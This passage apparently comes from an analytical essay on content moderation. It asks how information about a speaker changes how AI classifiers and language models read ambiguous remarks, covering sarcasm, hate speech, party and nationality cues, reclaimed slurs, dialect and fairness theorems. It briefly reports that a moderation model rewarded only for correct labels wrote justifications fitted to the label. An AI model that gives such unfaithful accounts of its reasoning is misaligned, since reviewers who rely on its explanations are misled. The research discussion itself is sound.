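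An author's earlier posts seem to help less when the text model is better. Kapil and Ekbal (2024), in *A Unified Multi task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-based Information*, used BERT, which is stronger than the earlier classifiers, and up to 200 past tweets per author. Adding the tweets raised the F1 score by 0.2 to 1.1 points on three datasets.

They also ran a separate hate classifier over 50 old tweets from each author. In one dataset, it flagged an average of 7 tweets per person among those who had posted a hateful tweet and 2.5 among those who had posted a neutral one, a ratio of about 2.8. General hostility is therefore much weaker evidence than an earlier threat against the same official, for which the worked example assumed a factor of 25. Even the hateful group's old tweets were mostly unobjectionable.

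### Sarcasm and the speaker's intention

An author's earlier posts help much more with sarcasm, where they often show that a harsh remark is harmless. Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, collected 9,767 replies that ended with the hashtag #sarcasm or #sarcastic, and an equal number of ordinary tweets. They removed the hashtags and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using different authors for training and testing. The text alone gave 75.4% accuracy. Adding the tweet being answered raised this to 77.3%, while adding information about the author instead, including earlier tweets, raised it to 84.9%.

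But the ordinary tweets came from people who had never used the hashtags, so the classifier could do well by identifying the sort of person who labels jokes on Twitter, without working out which of that person's tweets were jokes. Being male, unverified and in a US time zone were strong signs of sarcasm. The classifier was 81.2% accurate when given only the words an author typically used, without the tweet itself. Testing on authors who weren't in the training data stops a classifier from memorising individuals, but it can still learn types of people. A moderator who already knows that the resident jokes a lot needs to know whether Friday's post is one of the jokes, and this experiment can't show how much earlier posts help with that.

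How much an author's earlier posts help a classifier also depends on who decides what a remark means. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) compared two sets of tweets, one labelled by the writers' own sarcasm hashtags and the other by outside annotators. The table shows the best F1 scores.

| Who decided | Text only | Author's past only | Both |
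|---|---|---|---|
| The author, by hashtag | 86.3 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Outside annotators | 71.1 | 54.6 | 73.9 |

An author's earlier posts alone predicted the author's own labels better than the tweet itself did, but they predicted outsiders' labels badly. Although the set labelled by outsiders had only 701 tweets, Oprea and Magdy checked their explanation by relabelling its tweets according to the hashtags they contained. The scores from earlier posts alone then rose to between 77 and 83. Outsiders had labelled 217 of the 407 hashtagged tweets as not sarcastic.

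The labels behind the hate speech results usually come from outsiders too. If an annotator who doesn't know the author labels a joke between friends as hate speech, a classifier that uses the author's earlier posts to recognize the joke is marked wrong. Small gains on such data are therefore weak evidence that earlier posts don't help determine what a speaker meant. They do suggest that earlier posts add little for a platform that wants to predict how strangers will take a post.

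Breitwieser (2022), in *Can Contextualizing User Embeddings Improve Sarcasm and Hate Speech Detection?*, tested the same design on sarcasm and hate speech. Adding up to 500 of an author's posts raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.9% for sarcasm, where writers had labelled their own posts, but only from 62.3% to 63.5% for hate speech on the platform Gab, where outsiders had done the labelling. Breitwieser gives the same explanation as Oprea and Magdy. When the sarcasm classifier was given other people's profiles instead, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so the gain came from the author's own past and not from extra data. Profiles built from old posts on one topic, such as school or politics, sometimes worked slightly better than general profiles for sarcasm, but never for hate speech.

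Recent posts were also more useful than old ones. In Oprea and Magdy's hashtag data, one method of summarising an author's past tweets scored 80.2 when it treated them all equally and 92.2 when it gave recent ones more weight. This supports discounting older evidence, at least for a habit such as sarcasm.

Still, sarcasm hashtags are an easy test of whether a classifier can recognise intention. People who use them want readers to get the joke, while someone making a veiled threat may want a moderator to miss it. The hashtag studies also tend to leave out unlabelled sarcasm between friends, which is the kind of banter moderators struggle with most. Bamman and Smith found that people were more likely to add the tag when they were less familiar with their audience, presumably because friends don't need it.

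### One sentence, three authors

Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021), in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier on text alone and another that also used the author's vocabulary and follower network. On the Waseem and Hovy data, the second scored 87.2 against 82.9, though these average scores don't show what happens to particular people. By estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, they confirmed that the author information produced the gain.

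Author information also reduced one kind of bias. The text-only classifier rated an invented insult about Muslims 75% likely to be racist, but an almost identical insult about Black people only 24% likely. It had apparently learned to react to particular words. The classifier with author information rated the second insult 55% likely to be racist, enough to label it as such.

Mosca and colleagues then gave that classifier the insult about Muslims, with its text unchanged, under three different authors chosen at random from people with different records. The classifier's probability of racism was 64% when the author had other racist tweets, 19% when the author had no hateful tweets, and 12% when the author had sexist ones.

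In the last section's terms, switching from the clean author to the racist one multiplied the odds by about 7.6. That might be reasonable for an ambiguous remark, but this sentence was openly hostile to a religious group, and an author's past should hardly matter when the words are nearly explicit. The classifier let the insult pass when someone with a clean record wrote it, which is the loophole that supporters of blind reading warn about. Three authors and one sentence are too few to show how common the problem is, but any platform can run the same check.

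### Classifying people instead of posts

Some researchers classify whole accounts as hateful or not, which may help with coded language, whose harmful meaning only insiders recognise. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018) found that hateful Twitter users used words associated with hate, violence and anger less often than ordinary users did. Searching an account's past posts for such words would therefore miss many hateful users. Newer systems combine an account's posts, activity and network, partly in the hope of catching coded messages.

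A label on a person, though, supplies at most a prior about what any one remark means, and *Like Sheep Among Wolves* notes that it may make occasional offenders harder to find. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) warns that platforms could suspend people for "contextual" factors instead of for a specific thing they wrote. One safeguard it suggests is to use the model only to find possible violations and leave the decision to a human.

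These labels can also last too long. *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (2021) followed Gab users month by month, and a user it labelled hateful in one month kept the label in every later month. That may be convenient for studying how a community changes, but as a moderation rule it would mean that the resident's fifty ordinary complaints could never offset one old threat.

Platforms already have suspension records that could serve as labels, but a classifier trained on them would learn patterns in both the tweet and the account. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that suspended Twitter accounts tended to be new, with low reputation and more flagged posts elsewhere. After adjusting for such differences, accounts with a hateful tweet still had about 66% higher odds of suspension than a comparison group.

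### Account fields in current prompts

Large language models can now take the author's details as ordinary text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) describes how researchers at Meta train such models on moderation tasks drawn from the company's products. The paper's example prompt contains the post, the account's name, bio, stated country and follower count, and recent content from the account. The policy follows as a series of steps, which the model reasons through before answering true or false. The system then compares the probability of a violation with a threshold.

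The recent posts are speaker history, and the stated country is a clue to group membership. The example has no field for past strikes, so the model gets some of what the person said but not the platform's earlier verdicts on it. Of the two, the posts are better to have. Including the country is harder to defend, because the model may treat a harmless speaker as typical of a nationality.

Liu and colleagues set out to compare training methods, and the older experiments are a poor guide to what each field adds. A language model may gain less on average from an author's earlier posts because it understands the text better, as BERT apparently did. But it may gain more on ambiguous remarks, because it can connect Tuesday's post about turnout with Friday's "deal with him", a connection that is lost when 20 tweets are averaged.

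Liu and colleagues found that the model has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it gives its answer, so its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. An ambiguous remark that deserves 50% could come out near 99%, and a rule requiring 90% confidence for a ban would then offer little protection. The researchers reduce the problem by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results.

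The explanations are also unreliable under some kinds of training. When the researchers rewarded only correct labels, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label. Also rewarding the quality of the reasoning made the explanations more faithful. Even so, a moderator who reads that a post "threatens an official" can't be sure whether the words or the account's country determined the decision. A platform can find out by rerunning the post without the country, without the recent posts, and with another person's details.

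## What language models do when told who is speaking

An attribution effect is a change in how people or models judge the same text when only the named speaker changes. Psychologists were testing for it by putting different names on the same text decades before anyone could try this on a model. Because only the name differs, the experimenter knows that it caused the change, but it is much harder to tell whether the change improved the judgment.

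### One sentence by Jefferson or Lenin

In the 1930s the American psychologist Irving Lorge asked people how strongly they agreed with a series of short quotations, each printed with a name. People tended to agree more with a quotation the more they respected the person named. One quotation, by Thomas Jefferson, called "a little rebellion now and then" a good thing. Readers who saw it under Lenin's name agreed with it less. Psychologists of the time took such results as evidence that putting a respected name on a statement increases people's agreement with it, whatever the words.

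Solomon Asch, later famous for his conformity experiments, disagreed. The British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* traces his interest in conformity to this research on suggestion, in which people gave an opinion and then heard an authority or a group contradict it. In 1948 Asch reported asking students what the rebellion passage meant. Those who saw Jefferson's name mostly took "rebellion" to mean agitation or peaceful political change, while those who saw Lenin's took it to mean violent revolution. On Asch's account, the two groups had judged different statements in the same words, so their different judgments were not unfair.

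If Asch was right, a gap in agreement doesn't show prejudice, since someone who accepts peaceful reform and opposes violent revolution ought to answer differently for Jefferson and Lenin. But his reply doesn't show that either group understood the sentence correctly. Jefferson wrote it to James Madison in January 1787, during an armed uprising of farmers in Massachusetts. Two weeks earlier, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Acts Against the Oppressions of the Government* (2022), he had told another correspondent that informing people through a free press was a better response to such "tumults" than punishment. The students who thought of peaceful change had inferred Jefferson's meaning from his reputation, as informed readers do, and it partly misled them. They were roughly right about his temperament but wrong about the event, because the rebels carried guns. Lenin never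 wrote the sentence, so the students who saw his name could not be right or wrong about what he meant by it.

### Party labels on manifesto statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, ran a similar experiment on a task closer to moderation. They removed the party names from 200 statements on immigration in Austrian election manifestos, then randomly assigned each statement one of four parties or none. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" and another the same sentence from the Social Democrats. Ten coders marked each statement as positive or negative about immigration, or as neutral or unclear. They rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under that of the far-right Freedom Party, while the names of the two centrist parties made no difference.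 The coders seemed to rely on the label when a statement was ambiguous.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, and to two of Meta's LLaMa models. Each model labelled every statement with each party name and with no party name, in a new session each time, and repeated the process ten times. The table shows how much each party name multiplied the odds of a more pro-immigration label, calculated from the regression coefficients for both experiments.

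| Party named | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The models shifted in the same directions as people, but further, and they also shifted for the centrist parties. Part of the gap arises because people answer less consistently, which makes any cue look weaker in this kind of regression. The Greens' name made a positive label 14 percentage points more likely, and the Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17 points more likely.

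Some of this looks like sound inference. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which is unclear in the same way as "Someone should deal with him on Friday". It probably means different things coming from a left-wing and a right-wing party, so knowing which party wrote it is useful evidence. Statements that models had marked neutral without a party label were the most likely to be marked differently with one, as Bayes' rule would predict for unclear words. In a second set of 200 statements, on less divisive subjects, party names had no systematic effect. That also makes sense, since a reader learns little from a party's name when the parties don't predictably differ on the topic.

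Other results are harder to defend. When a statement was attributed to the Freedom Party, the OpenAI models were more likely than people to downgrade it from positive to neutral, so the name sometimes outweighed fairly clear words. When a statement already seemed negative, adding that party's name made all four models call it negative almost every time, while people did so 80% of the time. Telling the models to disregard the party didn't remove the effect. A platform that wants a blind reading therefore has to delete the name from the prompt, because asking the model to ignore it may not work.

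Whether the models gave the Greens' name too much weight depends on how often the Greens mean something favourable when they use such words. The experiment can't settle that, because it had no record of what the drafters meant. The labels were also assigned at random, so most were false, and even a reasonable inference from "We Greens" would usually have led away from what the real author meant. The researchers needed false labels to isolate the effect of the name, but this kept them from testing whether a true label would have helped.

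### A person from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested whether models rate a statement differently when told the speaker's nationality. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics, for a total of 192,000 assessments. When no source was named, agreement among the models was above 90%, although they were built by companies in the United States, China and France. When the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China, agreement scores fell in all four models, and fell most in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner.

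*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) discusses a case in which a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement from a model when no source was given and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese individual "is expected to align with the Chinese government's position".

Asch's defence doesn't work here, because the statement was plain and a Chinese author would not have changed what it meant. The model seems to have assessed whether a typical Chinese person would say such a thing instead. Even as a guess about the speaker, this is poor reasoning, since someone who openly departs from their government's line probably means it. Loi argues that a reader's expectations of a source should come from its documented record and public commitments. Nationality provides neither, so "prejudice" seems the right word in this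 case.

It is less clear what the prejudice is. Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias, while Loi thinks the examples point to a narrower penalty on people whose views don't fit what the model expects of them. A general bias would make every ambiguous remark by a Chinese user look worse, but the narrower penalty would fall mainly on users who disagree with their government. The University of Zurich, where Germani and Spitale work, warned that effects like these could cause serious problems in content moderation and hiring. However, the experiment measured how far the models agreed with statements, whereas a model moderating content has to decide what someone meant. The models also wrote the 4,800 statements themselves, so there was no author whose meaning could be checked.

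### When the name doesn't fit the argument

Loi's own work uses partisan sources. It began with 26 exploratory runs in December 2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o usually rated the strength of one argument several times under different names. In one run, an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, scored 0.65 out of 1 with no name attached and 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats. The model's explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, an argument for loosening the debt brake scored 0.10 higher under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The explanation was that if even Lindner wanted reform, the economic need must be severe.

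Both runs used Claude Sonnet 4. It counted a surprising source against the argument in one run and in favour of it in the other, without giving a rule for when each should apply. Either inference could be right in a particular case, but a platform couldn't rely on a model that switches between them. People can detect this inconsistency even when nobody knows the correct answer. However, the runs were small, and most ratings came one after another in the same conversation, so earlier scores could have influenced later ones. In eight runs, the name changed nothing.

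Loi then ran a preregistered study, with each rating made in a separate request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security 0.36 on average when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. An argument about civil rights averaged 0.74 from CODEPINK and 0.72 from College Republicans. The effect of the name therefore depended on the argument, since a general preference for College Republicans would have raised both scores by about the same amount. Loi found similar patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only small ones in GPT-4o. A poor fit between speaker and argument can't be the whole explanation, because in Sonnet 4.5 the effect also differed between two German groups that Loi had placed on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

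The written evaluation of the CODEPINK version included doubt about whether the group had really made the argument. The doubt is sensible, but it concerns who wrote the text, which doesn't affect how strong the reasoning is. Loi wants models to judge separately how good an argument is, how credible its source is, and whether the attribution is genuine.

The same separation would help with ambiguous remarks. Suppose a resident who has always been mild posts something vicious about the official. Somebody may have broken into the account, as users told the Oversight Board had happened to them. A model that suspects this should report it as a suspicion about the account. If it instead decides that such a mild person must have been joking, it may leave a real threat in place.

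Loi doesn't think models should ignore sources altogether. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but most of what people tell a model is testimony. The model can't check testimony directly, so who is speaking and what they stand to lose by saying it are evidence. An ambiguous remark is closer to testimony than to a proof, since nobody can inspect the speaker's intention. This supports informed reading in principle, but none of the experiments so far shows that models do it well.

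### What an experiment would need

When a question has a known correct answer, researchers can tell whether naming the speaker makes a model less accurate. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) supplies the model with a wrong answer to such questions, changes only who is said to hold it, and checks whether the model moves towards it. In one pair of prompts, each prompt first identifies the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then gives the wrong answer in an identical sentence. The study concludes that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are not interchangeable, so a platform that has tested one still needs to test the other.

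Models aren't always more easily swayed than people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of comments on 32 news headlines. Different groups were given different accounts of the source, such as a human or a human working with AI. These cues biased people's judgements more than those of language models. The result may differ from the Austrian experiment's because the task was different. A logical fallacy can be found in the comment itself, while a reader may rely on the party's name to interpret a vague sentence about immigration.

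Ambiguous remarks rarely come with a record of what the author meant. The author knows, but someone who made a threat has a strong reason to deny it. The sarcasm hashtags used to train classifiers are the closest thing to such a record, and threats have no equivalent.

A useful experiment would take real remarks with their true authors' names and establish independently what each one meant. Researchers could ask authors privately soon after they posted, ask the people the remarks were aimed at, and look at what happened next. They could then count a model's errors when it reads the remarks with and without the names. If it made fewer errors with the names, the names helped on average, although the errors could still fall more heavily on some groups than others.

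### Reading twice

A platform can find out how much its own system relies on the speaker without waiting for that experiment. The Zurich researchers advise users, according to the science news service idw, to run the same question with and without the source and compare the results. They say that a changed answer probably means bias. This goes too far for ambiguous remarks, where a change shows only that the information about the speaker affected the answer. An informed reading should differ from a blind one when the speaker's past is relevant.

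The model would first read the remark and its setting, with everything about the speaker removed, and estimate the probability of a threat. It would then make a second estimate from the same prompt plus the resident's earlier posts. The platform would log both estimates and exactly what it had added to the prompt.

In the earlier worked example, the blind reading is 4% and the informed one 50%, so a reviewer can see from the log that the resident's past multiplied the odds by almost 25, and can ask whether it deserves that much weight. If the added posts contain a threat against the same official, that weight may be justified. If they contain only general hostility, Kapil and Ekbal's comparison of old tweets suggests a factor nearer 3, which would raise 4% to only about 10%. In that case, a jump to 50% would suggest that the model had overreacted.

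The blind and informed readings need to happen in separate conversations. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models facing moral dilemmas committed to a position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement than when the same content had no such label. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones, and it depended mainly on the word "your". A model that sees its blind reading before making the informed one may stick to it, and the log would then understate how much the speaker's past affects the reading.

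Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. The OpenAI models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested varied between runs even at the setting that makes answers most predictable. A platform should therefore repeat each reading several times and compare averages. It should also run a control that replaces the resident's posts with a stranger's. If a stranger's ordinary posts raise the probability as much as the resident's do, the model is reacting to the presence of a file rather than its contents.

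The check has limits even when a platform does all this. The blind reading still depends on the model's prior, and the model may still be able to tell who is speaking. A current model will probably recognise Jefferson's sentence whatever name is printed beneath it, and an ordinary user's dialect, nickname or replies in the thread can reveal a lot about them. Even when both readings agree, both may be wrong in the same way. A school system with no relevant history for the Tennessee girl could have misread her message both times.

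Averages can hide the problem too. If a name makes half of a group's remarks look worse and the other half look better by the same amount, the average difference is zero, although the model has changed its reading of every remark. Loi's results suggest this could happen, since the effect of a source depended on the text. A platform should look at the shift for each remark, starting with the shifts that would change the label.

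Over time, platforms could use the log to help judge which reading is more accurate, because some speakers explain themselves, some appeals succeed, and a few threats lead to something worse. If the informed reading is well calibrated, about half of the remarks it rated 50% likely to be threats should turn out to have been threats. But platforms will mostly learn the truth about users who appealed or whose cases reached the police, and these users may be very different from those who had a post removed and didn't object.

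## Group membership, reclaimed words and unequal error rates

A platform might choose blind reading because it doesn't want to judge people by their group. But some words mean different things in different communities, so a blind reader effectively has to guess which community the speaker belongs to. The clearest example is a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted community use among themselves to express pride or closeness.

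### What a blind reader assumes about a slur

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word, and the f-word that targets gay men. Their 21 annotators belonged to the communities that have reclaimed these words. Seeing only the text, they judged each post twice on whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, once supposing the author belonged to the community and once supposing the author didn't.

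The researchers then compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates how likely a text is to be an attack on someone's identity. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported when they supposed that an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 when they supposed that a member had. Perspective has no information about who wrote a post, but in effect it scored these posts as if outsiders had written all of them, and it gave none a score below 0.40.

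Perspective's hidden assumption about the speaker depends on the word. For the f-word, the gaps between its scores and people's answers about members and non-members were almost the same (0.30 and 0.31). For the b-word, Perspective agreed slightly better with the answers about members, which Chance and colleagues connect to the word's spread in mainstream speech and advertising.

*Policy Over Purpose* used the same 300 posts to test newer systems. It compared four moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective with the annotators' majority view of whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was worst for the n-word, where only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use of all three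 slurs and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it mainly to screen requests that people send to chatbots, but a platform that used it to remove posts like these would remove nearly all of them.

However, the annotators and the models were not answering quite the same question. The annotators' instructions began, "Suppose the author is in-group." The basic prompt for the models included no information about the author, so a model may have reasonably called a post derogatory because its author could have been an outsider. A second prompt included an instruction to assume that the author was a member of the group, along with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With this prompt, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model agreed more with the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat agreed less. Because the second prompt changed several things at once, the experiment can't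 show how much the information about the author helped.

ShieldGemma, another of the moderation models, improved mainly by becoming more lenient, without getting much better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average estimate of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two estimates fell by almost the same amount.

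The annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, and only a little on the b-word. The models' agreement with the majority was likewise highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, so their poor result on the n-word may be partly due to how weak that majority was. This doesn't explain WildGuard's result, because it would have flagged the posts however the annotators had voted. All the language models in the audit date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

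### Dialect

An AI that doesn't know who is speaking can consistently misread a whole dialect. In 2019, the toxicity classifier Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic, although speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found evidence of systematic racial bias in all five sets of tweets it used to train classifiers.

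*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the problem to the people who had labelled the training data. One classifier in the study wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English associated with white speakers. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both results are possible only if annotators had labelled nearly all of the African American English tweets offensive, which left few tweets for the classifier to get wrong in this way. A platform that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for these speakers.

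The researchers then asked paid raters whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 when raters saw only the text. It was 0.44 when they were also told the tweet's dialect, and the same when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers had no record of what the tweeters meant, so the experiment shows that the added information changed the ratings, but not whether it made them more accurate.

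Software assigned the dialect label using only the words of the tweet, so raters learned something that a reader familiar with the dialect would have noticed unaided. Some of the harm that blind reading does to a group comes from readers who don't know how the group talks. A platform can reduce that harm by using readers who do, without collecting anything about the speaker.

### Two thousand identical remarks

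Informed reading creates a different inequality even when every probability is right. In the town hall example, Bayes' rule gave "Someone should deal with him on Friday" a 50% chance of being a threat if the speaker had threatened the official before, and about 4% if nothing was known against the speaker. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 such remarks from speakers who have made threats before and 1,000 from others, and removes any remark with at least a 50% chance of being a threat.

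| | Speakers with a past | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 500 | 40 |
| Harmless remarks | 500 | 960 |
| Informed probability | 50% | 4% |
| Harmless remarks removed | 500 | 0 |
| Threats missed | 0 | 40 |

The estimates are calibrated, because half of the remarks rated 50% likely to be threats are threats, as are 4% of those rated 4% likely. But all harmless remarks by speakers with a past are removed, a false positive rate of 100%. The rate for everyone else is zero, and all of their real threats are missed.

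A blind reader can't tell the two sets apart. Of the 2,000 remarks, 540 are threats, so a blind reader who knows this gives every remark a 27% chance of being a threat. This is higher than the 4% for an unknown resident because half of these remarks come from people who have made threats before. At the 50% threshold, the platform removes nothing and misses all 540 threats. At 25%, it removes everything, including 1,460 harmless remarks. Either way, the two sets have the same false positive rate, but only because the platform treats every remark alike.

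Error rates can also become unequal between communities that the AI doesn't consider. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 ambiguous remarks in one neighbourhood come from speakers with a record of violations, compared with 50 in another. An AI that knows each speaker's record but not their address might remove 100 of 868 harmless remarks in the first neighbourhood (11.5%) and 25 of 937 in the second (2.7%). A harmless remark from the first neighbourhood would be over four times as likely to be removed. If some of the recorded violations were mistaken strikes, they would widen the gap without any real difference in how people behave.

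### Why a better score can't remove the conflict

Even a more careful method can almost never keep its estimates calibrated and also treat the two groups equally. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* using three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, harmless cases receive the same average score in both groups, and so do harmful cases. All three can hold together only if the two groups have the same share of harmful cases or if prediction is perfect.

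A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of threats in a group, x the average score of its threats, and y the average score of its harmless remarks. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score must equal p:

> px + (1 − p)y = p

This rearranges to:

> y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that a remark in the group is a threat. In the example, the odds are 1 for speakers with a past and 1/24 for the others. If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is a single number, which can't equal both 1 and 1/24. The only exception is when x is 1 and y is 0, because the division is then undefined and the original equation holds for any p. That would require perfect prediction, which no reader can achieve with truly ambiguous remarks.

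The informed reader in the example satisfies calibration but scores harmless remarks at 50% in one set and 4% in the other. The blind reader scores them at 27% in both sets, which is too low for one set and too high for the other. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human moderator. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction.

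Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for decisions instead of scores. Her formula relates the false positive rate to the share of harmful cases (p), the precision of the flags, and the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that go unflagged).

> false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a system that flags threats has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate for each of two groups, and each group posts 1,000 ambiguous remarks. In the first group, 500 are threats. The system catches 400 of them and also flags 100 of the 500 harmless remarks, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 100 are threats. The system catches 80 of them and also flags 20 of the 900 harmless remarks, a false positive rate of 2.2%. A harmless remark from the first group is therefore nine times as likely to be flagged,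 even though precision and miss rate are the same for both groups.

To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 2.2% while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, the system would have to miss about 91% of the first group's threats. It could instead raise the second group's rate to 20% by flagging another 160 harmless remarks from that group, but then only 31% of the second group's flags would be correct, and a moderator would have good reason to ask which group a flagged speaker came from.

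Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Both claims could be true because the rearrest rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

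### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The theorems show that some fairness criterion must be given up, but not which one. The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues for giving up equal false positive rates, because unequal rates are not in themselves unfair. His example is a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organizers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. Since more men are tall, the organizers will wrongly exclude a larger share of the men who are short enough to go than of the women who are. They could equalize the rates only by excluding some women while accepting men with the same stride length, who are just as likely to be too tall.

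The same is true of the remarks about the official. To equalize the false positive rates, the platform would have to remove remarks that are 4% likely to be threats, leave up those that are 50% likely, or use a different threshold for each group. On Long's view, fairness requires a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone a mistake might harm. If a 50% chance is too weak a reason to remove someone's post, the platform should raise the threshold for everybody. In the example, any threshold above 50% would leave up all 500 harmless remarks by speakers with a past, but also their 500 threats.

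This argument seems right if the estimates are calibrated to what speakers meant, but in practice a platform can usually calibrate them only to what annotators thought speakers meant. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the labels will show a high rate of abuse among its speakers. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated to those labels and still treat the people it misreads unfairly, and its defenders can cite the high rate to explain the unequal error rates. Long acknowledges a similar problem with COMPAS, which is meant to predict new crimes but can be checked only against new arrests. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a good reason to ask people who know the community to check a sample of the labels, rather than to set different thresholds.

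An earlier threat is at least the speaker's own doing. A speaker whose 50% comes from nationality or dialect did nothing to earn it.

### When a stereotype supplies the meaning

In *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*, Peet (2017) calls the wrong that such a speaker suffers "interpretative injustice". It occurs when a listener's prejudiced stereotype leads them to hear a message that the speaker never meant to convey. Peet adapts the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, faces a false charge of rape. In Peet's version, someone overhears Robinson explain that he visited his accuser because "she seemed vulnerable". He means that she needed help, but a listener who thinks of Black men as predators hears him admit that she was an easy target.

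Peet describes three harms. The speaker can't get the message across, other people hold the speaker responsible for something the speaker never said, and the misreading seems to confirm the stereotype. Corrections may make things worse, because a listener who already distrusts the speaker will see them as an attempt to take back the original statement. An appeal to a platform may therefore fail to correct a misreading if the person or model reviewing it relies on the same stereotype.

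Peet argues that prejudice takes away a speaker's chance of being understood, even though a defender of the platform might say that the remark was ambiguous and a fair reader could have misunderstood it too. He compares this to throwing away someone's lottery ticket because of their race. The owner had a right to be in the draw, even though the ticket would probably have lost.

Peet defines a prejudiced stereotype as a generalization about a group that doesn't respond properly to evidence. He accepts that accurate generalizations usually help listeners work out what a speaker means. A platform can test a model for prejudiced stereotypes by giving it the speaker's nationality and a remark about an official, then adding fifty of the speaker's ordinary posts about that official. If the estimated probability of a threat hardly falls, the model is still relying on the stereotype despite the evidence.

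### When the group clears a speaker

Ignoring a speaker's group can also be unjust. *Interpretive injustice* (Dominik, 2025) defines the wrong as interpreting someone from one social and linguistic group by the conventions of another, when the two differ in ways that matter. This doesn't require a hostile stereotype. A moderator who has never heard of reclaimed slurs, and who sincerely interprets words the same way for everyone, commits this injustice by reading one as an insult when someone uses it to greet a friend.

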